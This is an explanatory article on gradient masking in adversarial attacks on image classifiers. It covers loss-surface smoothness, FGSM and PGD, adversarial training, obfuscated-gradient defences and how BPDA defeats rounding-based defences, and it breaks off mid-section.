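# Gradient masking and non-smooth loss surfaces in adversarial attacks on image classifiers

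## The loss as a function of the pixels, and the attacks that search it

Gradient masking occurs when a machine-learning model's gradients do not lead to adversarial examples that exist nearby. An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly altered so that the model gets it wrong. For images, the change is often too small for a person to notice. Most methods of finding such inputs follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. Where the gradient is missing, zero, random or misleading, these methods find nothing, and the model looks more secure than it is. Researchers named the problem in work from 2016 and 2017, and have found it mostly in defences that withstood one attack but failed against another.

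### From an image to a loss

An image classifier takes an image and returns one of a fixed set of labels. CIFAR-10, a dataset that much of this research uses, has ten labels (cat, truck and so on). Its colour images are 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store each number as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers usually work with that number divided by 255.

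From the image $x$ a neural network computes one score per label. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the classifier returns the label with the largest one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true label $y$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log p_y .$$

Suppose a classifier has three labels, the first of which is correct, and produces logits of 3, 1 and 0. The correct label gets a probability of 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If a change to the image moves the logits to 1.5, 2 and 0, the probability falls to 0.35, the loss rises to 1.05, and the classifier returns the second label. With $K$ labels, the classifier is always right when the loss is below $\log 2$ and always wrong when it is above $\log K$, but it can be either in between. Attackers work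 with the loss because it usually changes gradually as the image changes, whereas the label stays the same until it switches abruptly.

Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. An attack holds the weights, the image and the label fixed and lets only the pixels vary. Writing $\delta$ for the perturbation, the list of changes that the attacker adds to the pixels, gives

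$$L(\delta) = -\log p_y(x + \delta).$$

This function is the loss surface: a landscape over 3,072 directions, with a separate landscape for every image.

The most common rule limits the attacker to changing each number in the image by at most a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, so the perturbation $\delta$ must satisfy $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert \le \varepsilon$. This maximum is the ℓ∞ norm of $\delta$, and the allowed perturbations form a box around the image. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets each number move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. An adversarial example is any point in the box at which the classifier returns a label other than the correct label $y$. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after a given attack has searched the box.

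### Jumps, kinks and smoothness

Whether a search can succeed depends on the shape of the loss surface, and mathematicians have precise terms for the ways a surface can be well behaved.

| Property | Condition | What failure looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous | The change in $L$ shrinks to zero as the change in $\delta$ does | A cliff: the loss jumps |
| Differentiable | Close enough up, one flat plane fits the surface at each point | A crease, or kink: the slope jumps but the loss does not |
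| Lipschitz | $\lvert L(\delta) - L(\delta')\rvert \le K \lVert \delta - \delta' \rVert$ for one fixed $K$ | A bank that steepens without limit until it is vertical |
| Smooth | $\lVert \nabla L(\delta) - \nabla L(\delta')\rVert \le \beta \lVert \delta - \delta' \rVert$ for one fixed $\beta$ | A slope that swings round over almost no distance |

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The constants matter as much as the properties, because even if a surface is continuous with a finite $K$, a very large $K$ means that an attacker who moves in steps of ordinary size can effectively face a jump in the loss.

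Most image classifiers contain ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, u)$, passing positive numbers on and replacing negative ones with zero. This function is continuous, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at $u = 0$. The logits of a network built from linear layers and ReLUs are therefore continuous and piecewise linear. Its loss surface is continuous and Lipschitz, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. The gradient has no single value at a kink, so software picks one of the available slopes. This choice rarely matters, because an attacker almost never lands exactly on a kink. Crossing many kinks in one step matters more, because the slope can change at each of them.

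### Following the gradient

Goodfellow and two co-authors gave a simple reason why such small changes can do so much damage. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$, then moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This change grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still moves by only $\varepsilon$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If all the weights are equally large, the noise typically changes the score by only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which is about 55 times smaller for a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker therefore needs little more than the right signs, which the gradient provides.

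That reasoning leads to the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big).$$

The method treats the loss surface as a plane across the box and moves to the corner where that plane is highest. In logistic regression, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so that corner has the highest loss in the box. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on FGSM images with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. A deeper network, which was only piecewise linear, still misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images in their test on all ten digits.

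On a curved surface the best corner according to the slope at $x$ may not be a high point at all. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes small steps instead and measures the slope afresh at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the box to the nearest point inside it. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the method performs gradient ascent on the loss. The search usually begins at a random point in the box.

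In this example of a single step, pixel values are in units of 1/255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The attacker runs the current image through the network to get the loss, then runs the computation backwards to get the gradient. One pixel value started at 120, is now 127 and has a positive slope. The step raises it to 129, but the budget allows at most 128, so the projection sets it to 128. A second value started at 200, is now 195 and has a slope of 0.0003. It moves to 197, and would move just as far if its slope were a thousand times larger, because the step uses only the slope's sign. A third value has a slope of exactly zero and does not move. The step updates the other 3,069 values at the same time by the same rule, and the next step begins from the new image.

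Both methods are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its defence, including the gradients. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees only the probabilities or logits that the model returns for each submitted image. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the label. A transfer attack needs no gradient from the target, because the attacker computes the perturbation on another model, the surrogate, and then submits the perturbed image to the target.

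### Training against the attack

If an attacker can find the high points of the surface, so can the person who trains the model. Adversarial training makes use of this: at every training step it replaces the images by adversarial examples generated against the current weights $\theta$, and then adjusts the weights to classify those correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as one problem inside another:

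$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The attack performs the inner maximization, and training performs the outer minimization. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that, with $T$ attack steps for each batch of images, each training step takes $T + 1$ times as long as in ordinary training.

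Danskin's theorem would justify this procedure, but it assumes a continuously differentiable loss, and Mądry and colleagues noted that ReLU units break that assumption. Training still lowered the adversarial loss steadily, which suggests that kinks alone do little harm. They trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD, and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

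### What a failed attack leaves open

Those last three figures come from different attacks on the same network with the same weights. Each is an upper bound on the network's true robustness, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists by producing one that anyone can check, but a failed attack doesn't prove robustness, because robustness is a claim about every point in the box and the attack has tried only a few. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image may move by up to 8 steps either way, the box holds up to $17^{3072}$ distinct 8-bit images, a number with about 3,780 digits. A 20-step attack tries about twenty of them. It is worth running because the slope is expected to point towards adversarial examples. When it fails, either the box holds none or the slope pointed elsewhere, and the failure alone doesn't show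 which.

Mądry and colleagues offered evidence that PGD comes close to the maximum loss. For five images from each of two datasets, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This evidence is good but limited, because it compares PGD only with itself. If the loss surface stalled every gradient search, the restarts could agree just as closely at a loss far below the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that there may be isolated higher maxima that gradient methods do not find.

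The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, but its results can still be wrong. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen published defences, almost all of which their proposers had tested with adaptive attacks. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, using tools that were already well known.

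### The origin of the term

The phrase "gradient masking" comes from work on attackers who have no access to the target classifier's gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, first posted in February 2016 and published in April 2017) assumed an attacker who could submit images to a remote classifier and see only the labels it returned. The attacker used those labels to train a substitute network, computed adversarial examples on the substitute, and sent them to the target. A classifier hosted by MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of them.

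Attacks transferred from a substitute network also defeated some defences. Papernot and colleagues introduced the term gradient masking for techniques that "construct a model that does not have useful gradients". Their example was the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar stored image, so its output has no slope to follow. Their main test case was defensive distillation, which trains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier network instead of plain labels. FGSM failed when they computed it on the distilled network, but succeeded when they computed it on an undistilled substitute and transferred the result. They supposed that distillation had flattened the surface around the training images without moving the regions where the network misclassifies images.

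A second experiment measured the gap on a digit classifier trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked with a budget of 0.3. Examples computed on the classifier itself succeeded 10.12% of the time, while examples from the substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time, although the second attacker knew far less. After training with a budget of 0.3, the rates fell to 0.91% and 1.31%. The paper concluded that resistance to very small perturbations is a form of masking, but that resistance to larger ones can be genuine.

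The November 2016 survey *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* explained that the word "masking" was chosen because such defences shrink the gradients during training and so hide them from the attacker. It also concluded more generally that a defence remains open to transfer attacks if it hampers the attacker's search but leaves the model's mistakes in place. About a year after the term appeared, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network can also learn to mask its gradients during training without anyone having designed it to.

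In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows from a defence's design, and distinguished three types. Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect because the defence contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the network or in its processing of the image, so the gradient from a single run is a poor estimate of the average. Vanishing and exploding gradients typically arise when a defence feeds its output back through a network many times, making the gradient extremely small or extremely large.

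"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) examined the nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The sample is small and comes from a single conference, but the defences had passed peer review, and most had failed within months.

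The two exceptions were both forms of adversarial training, and both kept the robustness that their proposers had claimed. Cascade adversarial training kept 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.015. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues at a budget of 0.031, close to the 45.8% that the original paper had reported.

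## Why a gradient step fails on a rough, broken or flat surface

A gradient gives the slope of the loss at a single point, but an attacker uses it to step away from that point. The step works if the slope stays roughly the same along the way. How far the attacker can rely on the slope depends on how quickly the gradient changes, and the constant $\beta$ in the definition of smoothness limits that rate.

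### How long a step can safely be

Let $g$ be the gradient at $\delta$, and let the attacker take a step $r$. On a surface with smoothness constant $\beta$, the gradient a fraction $t$ of the way along the step differs from $g$ by at most $\beta t \lVert r \rVert$. Adding up the slopes along the whole step gives

$$L(\delta + r) \;\ge\; L(\delta) + g \cdot r - \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert r \rVert^2 .$$

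The term $g \cdot r$ is the rise that the attacker predicts from the slope, and the last term is the most by which that prediction can be too high. An appendix to *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) derives the error bound by the same route. If the attacker moves along the gradient, so that $r = \alpha g$, the inequality becomes

$$L(\delta + \alpha g) - L(\delta) \;\ge\; \alpha \lVert g \rVert^2 \left(1 - \frac{\alpha\beta}{2}\right).$$

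The right-hand side is positive only if $\alpha$ is below $2/\beta$. A longer step may still raise the loss, but the bound no longer guarantees it. No higher limit on $\alpha$ would guarantee an increase, because on the upside-down parabola $L = -\beta\delta^2/2$, a step with $\alpha = 2/\beta$ jumps over the peak and lands at the same height on the other side, and any longer step lands lower.

As $\beta$ grows, the safe step and the progress it guarantees shrink in proportion. At a jump in the loss, no finite $\beta$ exists, so no step is safe. Where the loss is perfectly flat, $\beta$ is zero and steps of any size are safe, but $g$ is also zero, so the attacker doesn't move.

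PGD moves every pixel by the same amount $\alpha$. If the $n$ pixels have an average absolute slope of $m$, the predicted rise in loss is $\alpha m n$ and the possible error is $\beta\alpha^2 n/2$, so the step is guaranteed to raise the loss only if $\alpha < 2m/\beta$. Slopes flatten near a peak, so the safe step gets shorter, but PGD's step stays the same length. Some overshooting is normal even on a smooth surface, and it does little harm if the peak is much broader than the step.

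### A ripple that reverses the slope

Take an image with a single pixel value and the loss

$$L(\delta) = \delta + 0.01\,\sin(1000\,\delta), \qquad \lvert\delta\rvert \le 8/255 .$$

The first term has a constant slope of 1, and the second adds a ripple that changes the loss by at most 0.01. The loss rises by about 0.06 across the range, so an attacker who compared its values at the two ends would see the trend.

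The gradient is $1 + 10\cos(1000\,\delta)$, which swings between −9 and 11. It is negative wherever the cosine is below −0.1, so at about 47% of all points it leads away from the higher end. The gradient's size doesn't reveal this, because it is typically about seven times the slope of the trend.

The ripple has $\beta = 10{,}000$, so $2/\beta$ is 0.0002. Even where the slope is steepest, the guarantee covers a move of only 0.0022, or about half of one 8-bit step. A common PGD step is 2/255, or 0.0078, which is longer than a whole ripple (0.0063). Starting from zero, PGD does this:

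| Step | $\delta$, in units of 1/255 | Loss | Slope | Next move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.0 | up 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0178 | 1.1 | up 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0159 | −9.0 | down 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0178 | 1.1 | up 2 |

From there, PGD alternates between 2 and 4 forever. The highest loss in the range is 0.0368, at $\delta = 0.0268$, and the loss at the far end is 0.0309. If the label flips at a loss of 0.03, PGD misses the adversarial examples in the range, and the classifier appears to have withstood the attack. A single FGSM step of 8 from the same starting point happens to find one.

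Shorter steps don't solve the problem. They obey the guarantee and raise the loss every time, but they lead to the top of the nearest ripple, at $\delta = 0.0017$ and a loss of 0.0116, and stay there. Such a point is a local maximum. (Attackers who write the same search as a minimization call it a local minimum.)

A ripple of height $a$ and frequency $\omega$ changes the loss by at most $a$, the slope by up to $a\omega$ and the curvature by up to $a\omega^2$. Replacing the ripple with $0.0001\,\sin(100{,}000\,\delta)$ makes it a hundred times smaller, too small to notice on a plot of the loss, but the gradient still swings between −9 and 11 and has the wrong sign 47% of the time. The loss values can therefore lie almost exactly on a straight line even when the gradient is useless.

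### Jumps and stairs

A jump causes a different kind of failure, because the slope on either side does not reflect it. Suppose the loss is $-\delta$ up to $\delta = 0.01$ and $2 - \delta$ beyond it. The slope is −1 wherever it exists, so an attacker who starts at zero and tries to increase the loss moves left, away from the jump. Spreading the jump over a narrow ramp makes the surface continuous but hardly helps. A ramp 0.001 wide has an average slope of about 2,000, but it covers only 1.6% of the range from −8/255 to 8/255, and the slope is still −1 everywhere else.

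Rounding $\delta$ down to the nearest multiple of 1/255 gives a staircase-shaped loss, with flat steps separated by jumps. This loss stays within 0.004 of the ripple's upward trend, closer than the ripple itself does. Its gradient is zero on the steps and doesn't exist at the sixteen jumps, where software usually returns zero too. PGD therefore ends where it began, whatever the step size.

An attacker can recognise the staircase failure by looking at the gradient. The ripple is harder to recognise because its gradient is large, varies from place to place and looks normal. To get past the staircase, the attacker has to get a slope from somewhere else. The ripple's slopes are correct but describe features too small to matter, and averaging them over a wide enough stretch would recover the trend.

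### Wrong signs across thousands of pixels

Real attacks move thousands of pixel values at once, so a step can still work when some of its signs are wrong. If all pixels have equally steep slopes and a fraction $q$ of the signs are wrong, the loss rises by $1 - 2q$ of the amount it would with every sign right. That is half the full rise when a quarter of the signs are wrong, but only about 6% of it when 47% are wrong.

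Suppose PGD attacks a loss that is the sum of 3,072 ripples like the one above, one for each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image. From a random starting point, the first step moves about 1,634 values up the trend and 1,438 down it, a net gain of 196. If the attacker takes very small steps, every value climbs to the top of its nearest ripple. The total loss then ends at about 30, typically varying by only about 1 between restarts, while the highest loss in the box is about 113. This is only a sketch, because pixels interact in a real network, but it shows that closely agreeing restarts, like those of Mądry and colleagues, can fall far short of the maximum.

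### Gradients in deep networks before training

A deep ReLU network has an enormous number of kinks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how these kinks affect the gradient. As the network gets deeper, gradients at different inputs become less correlated. Athalye and colleagues later used "shattered" in a different sense. Here, every gradient is correct and no operation is non-differentiable by design.

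"The Shattered Gradients Problem" computed gradients at 256 evenly spaced inputs for networks with one input, one output, 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer and random, untrained weights. With one hidden layer, the gradient looked like Brownian motion as the input changed, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input was unrelated to the gradient at the next.

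The gradients at two inputs become less correlated with depth because the inputs share fewer active paths through the network. Each gradient is a sum over all paths, and a path contributes only if every ReLU unit along it is on. Suppose that half of the units in each layer are on for any given input, and a quarter are on for both inputs. Then each layer halves the fraction of the first input's active paths that are also active for the second. After $L$ layers, the correlation between the two gradients is $1/2^L$, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

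Residual networks, or ResNets, have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that part of the signal bypasses the ReLU units. In these networks the correlation falls as $(3/4)^L$, so it takes 24 layers to fall as far as it does in ten layers of a plain network. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network to a standard range, slows the decline much further, to roughly $1/\sqrt{L}$. For a 100-layer residual network with batch normalization, Balduzzi and colleagues predicted a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's contribution is scaled down to a tenth. In a plain network of that depth, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero. They saw the same pattern when they fed CIFAR-10 images to untrained convolutional networks. The structure in the gradients disappeared with depth in the plain networks but was still visible at 50 layers in the residual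 ones.

The analysis applies to random weights, so it doesn't show that trained deep classifiers naturally mask their gradients. Its authors expected training to reduce the shattering. The assumption about shared units also describes two unrelated images, whereas moving between two points within 8/255 of each other should switch far fewer units and change the gradient much less. There is some evidence that training smooths the surface near the data. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports that late in training, the density of linear regions (the kink-free pieces of a ReLU network's surface) drops around the data while robustness rises.

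### Curvature before and after adversarial training

For trained networks, the curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels is more direct evidence. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the slope with respect to each pixel changes as any pixel changes. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions (3,072 for CIFAR-10). On a twice-differentiable surface, $\beta$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue anywhere in the box.

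Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured these eigenvalues for an 18-layer residual network, ResNet-18, before and after up to 20 extra rounds of training on adversarial examples. Between kinks, a ReLU network's logits have no curvature at all, so an exact second derivative would miss most of what an attacker runs into. They therefore compared gradients a finite distance apart, which takes in the kinks between the two points. Averaged over 100 test images, the curvature was large in only a few directions, and it fell sharply after the extra training. They plotted the eigenvalues without listing them, but they did publish the accuracy under several attacks with a budget of 4/255:

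| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Original network | After adversarial fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM (one step) | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool (repeated linear approximations) | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Only PGD corrects its direction as it moves, so the gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD is a rough measure of how much the loss surface bends within the box. After fine-tuning, the gap shrank from 37.8 percentage points to 4.1. One step does nearly as well as twenty on the fine-tuned network, so a more robust network can also be easier to attack efficiently.

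To test whether low curvature causes robustness or only accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained networks without adversarial examples but with a penalty on how much the gradient changes over a short distance. At a budget of 8/255, their ResNet-18 kept 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0.0% for ordinary training. This suggests that lower curvature accounts for a good part of the benefit of adversarial training.

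A penalty on gradients could have produced that result by hiding the adversarial examples. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports that a published network trained with this penalty had 35.5% accuracy under PGD and 33.5% under AutoAttack, a standard set of three gradient attacks and one query attack. The small difference makes masking an unlikely explanation.

### Newer measurements

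Curvature may depend on the learning rate as well as on adversarial training. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that a larger learning rate in ordinary training lowers the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian. Their proof assumes, among other conditions, that the loss is twice differentiable and that training has nearly converged. Their experiments measured the stability of explanation maps computed from gradients and did not test attacks on the label. If they are right, two undefended networks with the same design can differ in curvature because they were trained with different learning rates.

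Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary at which the predicted label changes. They replaced the ReLU units with a smooth alternative so that second derivatives exist, and found that adversarial training flattens the boundary. The training method mattered much more than the architecture or the accuracy on ordinary images.

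Some measures avoid the Hessian altogether. The ELLE penalty, which Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024 and *SORA* (2026) restates, picks two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ in the box and a point $x_c$ on the line between them, a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $x_a$ to $x_b$. It then squares the difference between the loss at $x_c$ and the value that a straight line would give:

$$E_{\text{lin}} = \big\lvert L(x_c) - (1-\alpha)L(x_a) - \alpha L(x_b) \big\rvert^2 .$$

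This score takes three evaluations of the network and no gradients, but it can miss the ripple. With the ripple, the difference before squaring can never exceed 0.02, and shrinking the ripple a hundredfold lowers that limit to 0.0002 while the gradient stays just as bad. A low score means that the loss values lie close to a straight line, but the slopes may still be wrong.

Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, measures how fast the higher derivatives grow, using the slope of a plot of the logarithm of the $n$th derivative's size against $n$. On the ripple, each derivative is about a thousand times as large as the one before, so the slope is about $\log 1000$, or 6.9. Shrinking the ripple while raising its frequency increases the slope. The measure would detect what ELLE misses, but Poschl tested it only on simple formulas, a two-dimensional toy dataset and small images of handwritten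 digits.

### Why undefended networks are still easy to attack

Ordinary networks have more sharply curved loss surfaces than adversarially trained ones, but PGD still defeats them almost every time. *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an undefended ResNet-18 had 90.47% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 0.07% under 20-step PGD and 0.01% under AutoAttack, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

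Part of the answer is scale. An ordinary network's loss surface bends enough across the box to spoil a single long step on many images, which is why 38% of the images survived FGSM in the table above, but it doesn't reverse often enough to defeat twenty short steps that each use a fresh gradient. Gomes followed the initial gradient direction outwards from many images and found that an undefended network's loss rose quickly and stayed high, while in masked networks, including some produced by single-step adversarial training, it rose sharply close to the image and then fell just as fast.

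The direction of the bend matters as well. The smoothness inequality allows for the worst case, in which the surface curves downwards under the attacker. If it curves upwards, the loss rises faster than the slope predicts, and curvature helps the attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues worked this out for a loss with constant curvature. Suppose the gradient has length $\lVert g \rVert$, the loss must rise by $c$ to flip the label, and the strongest upward curvature, $\nu$, lies along the gradient. The smallest perturbation that flips the label then has length

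$$\lVert r^* \rVert = \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g \rVert^2}} - 1\right).$$

With $\lVert g \rVert = c = 1$, this length is close to 1 when the surface is nearly flat, one half when $\nu = 4$ and one third when $\nu = 12$. In their CIFAR-10 network, the gradient did lean towards the direction of strongest curvature. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

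*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) goes further and reports that within a few epochs (passes through the training data), the loss becomes approximately convex around the training images, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. On a truly convex surface, a gradient step of any length raises the loss by at least the predicted amount, and the limit of $2/\beta$ no longer matters. Real surfaces are probably not convex everywhere, since Paiton and colleagues found that the decision boundary bends inwards in some directions and outwards in others at every point they measured.

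An attacker can also get many gradient signs wrong and still fool an undefended network, because small perturbations in many different directions can cross a decision boundary. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74. Paiton and colleagues found that a length of 0.25, about a seventh of that, cut a normally trained network's accuracy to 1.91%, while an adversarially trained one kept 79.93%. They then searched for further adversarial directions at right angles to those already found. At a length of 0.5, each of the first ten directions fooled the normally trained network on every image.

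A surface can also be very steep without being rough, and steepness alone gives no protection. Bai and colleagues enlarged each image by inserting rows and columns of constant pixels. Accuracy on unaltered images rose to 95.63%, but the network learned very steep slopes along the inserted pixels, and PGD followed them until accuracy fell to 0.00%. When they reset the inserted pixels to their constant value after the attack, accuracy recovered to 88.11%. They presented the reset as a way to locate the steep directions and did not claim it was an unbeatable defence. The attack did not account for the reset, and an attacker who knew about it could use the whole perturbation budget on the original pixels.

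## Discontinuities built into the classifier

A network made of linear layers and ReLU units is continuous, although its gradient can change abruptly. The loss can jump only if the classifier has a component that rounds, sorts or selects, so that a tiny change in the component's input can change its output by a large amount. Some designers add such components to resist attacks, and others use them to save memory or energy. The component's gradient is zero or unrepresentative of how its output changes, so the attacker has to find a replacement gradient.

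### Rounding the pixels

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value by a row of ones followed by zeros, like the column in a thermometer. With $l$ levels, entry $k$ of the code for a pixel value $x$ is

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In a ten-level thermometer encoding, a pixel value of 0.66 exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 through 0.6 but not 0.7, so its code is 1111110000. If the value rises, the code stays the same until it passes 0.7, when the seventh entry switches from 0 to 1. The network's first layer computes weighted sums of the entries, so each sum then jumps by the seventh entry's weight, however little the pixel moved. As a function of the pixel value, the loss is therefore a staircase that jumps at the thresholds and is flat between them. Buckman, Roy and two co-authors proposed the encoding at ICLR 2018 to break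 the nearly linear behaviour that makes FGSM effective.

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to a coarser grid. Three bits give eight levels, so 0.66 becomes 5/7, or about 0.71. JPEG compression describes each 8 × 8 block of the image by the strengths of 64 wave patterns and rounds those strengths. If a perturbation moves none of them across a rounding boundary, it disappears. Both methods return an image that looks much like the original, which helps the attacker.

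### Borrowing a slope from a smooth stand-in

Let $h$ be the rounding step and $F$ the loss that the network computes from the rounded image, so the attacker faces $F(h(x))$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x F(h(x)) = J_h(x)^\top \, \nabla F\big|_{h(x)},$$

where $J_h$ is the matrix of slopes of $h$'s outputs with respect to its inputs. The second factor is an ordinary network gradient and contains everything the attacker wants to know. The first factor is zero almost everywhere and wipes it out. But rounding hardly changes the image, so $h(x) \approx x$, and the slope matrix of the function $x$ is the identity. Putting the identity in place of $J_h$ gives

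$$\nabla_x F(h(x)) \approx \nabla F\big|_{h(x)} .$$

The attacker rounds the image, runs it through the network, computes the gradient with respect to the rounded image, and uses that gradient to update the unrounded image. Researchers who train networks with discrete units already used this method, which they called the straight-through estimator.

The replacement works because the staircase has a slope of 1 when measured over several stairs, which is how far the attacker intends to move. The approximation $h(x) \approx x$ isn't enough by itself, because functions with similar values can have different slopes. On the one-pixel staircase of the previous section, PGD never left its starting point, but with the identity as the replacement it reaches the end of the range in four steps of 2/255.

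The general method covers a non-differentiable layer $h$ anywhere in the network. Suppose that the earlier layers turn the image into $a(x)$, that $h$ turns $a$ into $b = h(a)$, and that the remaining layers turn $b$ into the loss $F(b)$. The attacker finds a differentiable function $g$ with $g(a) \approx h(a)$ and computes

$$J_a(x)^\top \, J_g(a)^\top \, \nabla F\big|_{b}, \qquad b = h(a).$$

Athalye and colleagues named this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The forward pass still uses $h$, so the loss, the label and $\nabla F$ all come from the real classifier. An attacker who used $g$ in both passes would be attacking a different, smoother model, and the result might not transfer to the real one. Against thermometer encoding, that version was many times less effective than BPDA. BPDA usually needs more steps than an ordinary gradient attack because each step is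 slightly wrong.

The identity doesn't fit thermometer encoding, which turns one number into ten. The stand-in that Athalye and colleagues used was

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1).$$

For a pixel value of 0.66, the function gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros, and rounding each entry up gives the true code. (The printed formula rounds down, which would give ten zeros and is presumably a slip.) The first six entries have a slope of 1 with respect to the pixel and the other four have a slope of 0, so the slope of the loss with respect to the pixel is the sum of its slopes with respect to the first six entries.

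Buckman and colleagues tested their defence with a gradient attack on the discrete codes, which left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. BPDA left 1% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. With adversarial training against the attack on the codes, they claimed 80%. Their own tests had already suggested that this white-box attack was weak, because adversarial examples computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network cut the accuracy further, to 67%. BPDA cut it to 30%, well below the 47% that PGD training keeps without the encoding, because the encoding had weakened the attack used in training.

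Guo and colleagues, also at ICLR 2018, proposed five transformations for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs with 1,000 labels. These were bit-depth reduction, JPEG, cropping and rescaling, deleting random pixels and filling them back in, and rebuilding the image from patches of clean images. With the strongest transformation, accuracy stayed above 60% in their tests. Athalye and colleagues replaced bit-depth reduction and JPEG with the identity function when computing gradients. For the last two methods, which are non-differentiable and random, they combined BPDA with averaging over the random choices. Accuracy under the strongest transformation fell to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered, and the attackers could choose which wrong label the classifier returned.

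### What rounding does protect

Rounding does give some protection. With ten levels and a budget of 8/255, an attack can move a pixel at 0.66 only between 0.629 and 0.691, so it cannot change the pixel's code. But if pixel values were spread evenly, about 56% of them would lie within reach of one of the nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, and the attacker can choose which of those to push across.

Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, turned this into a bound. They count the thresholds $\tau_{j,k}$ within the budget of each input value $x_j$:

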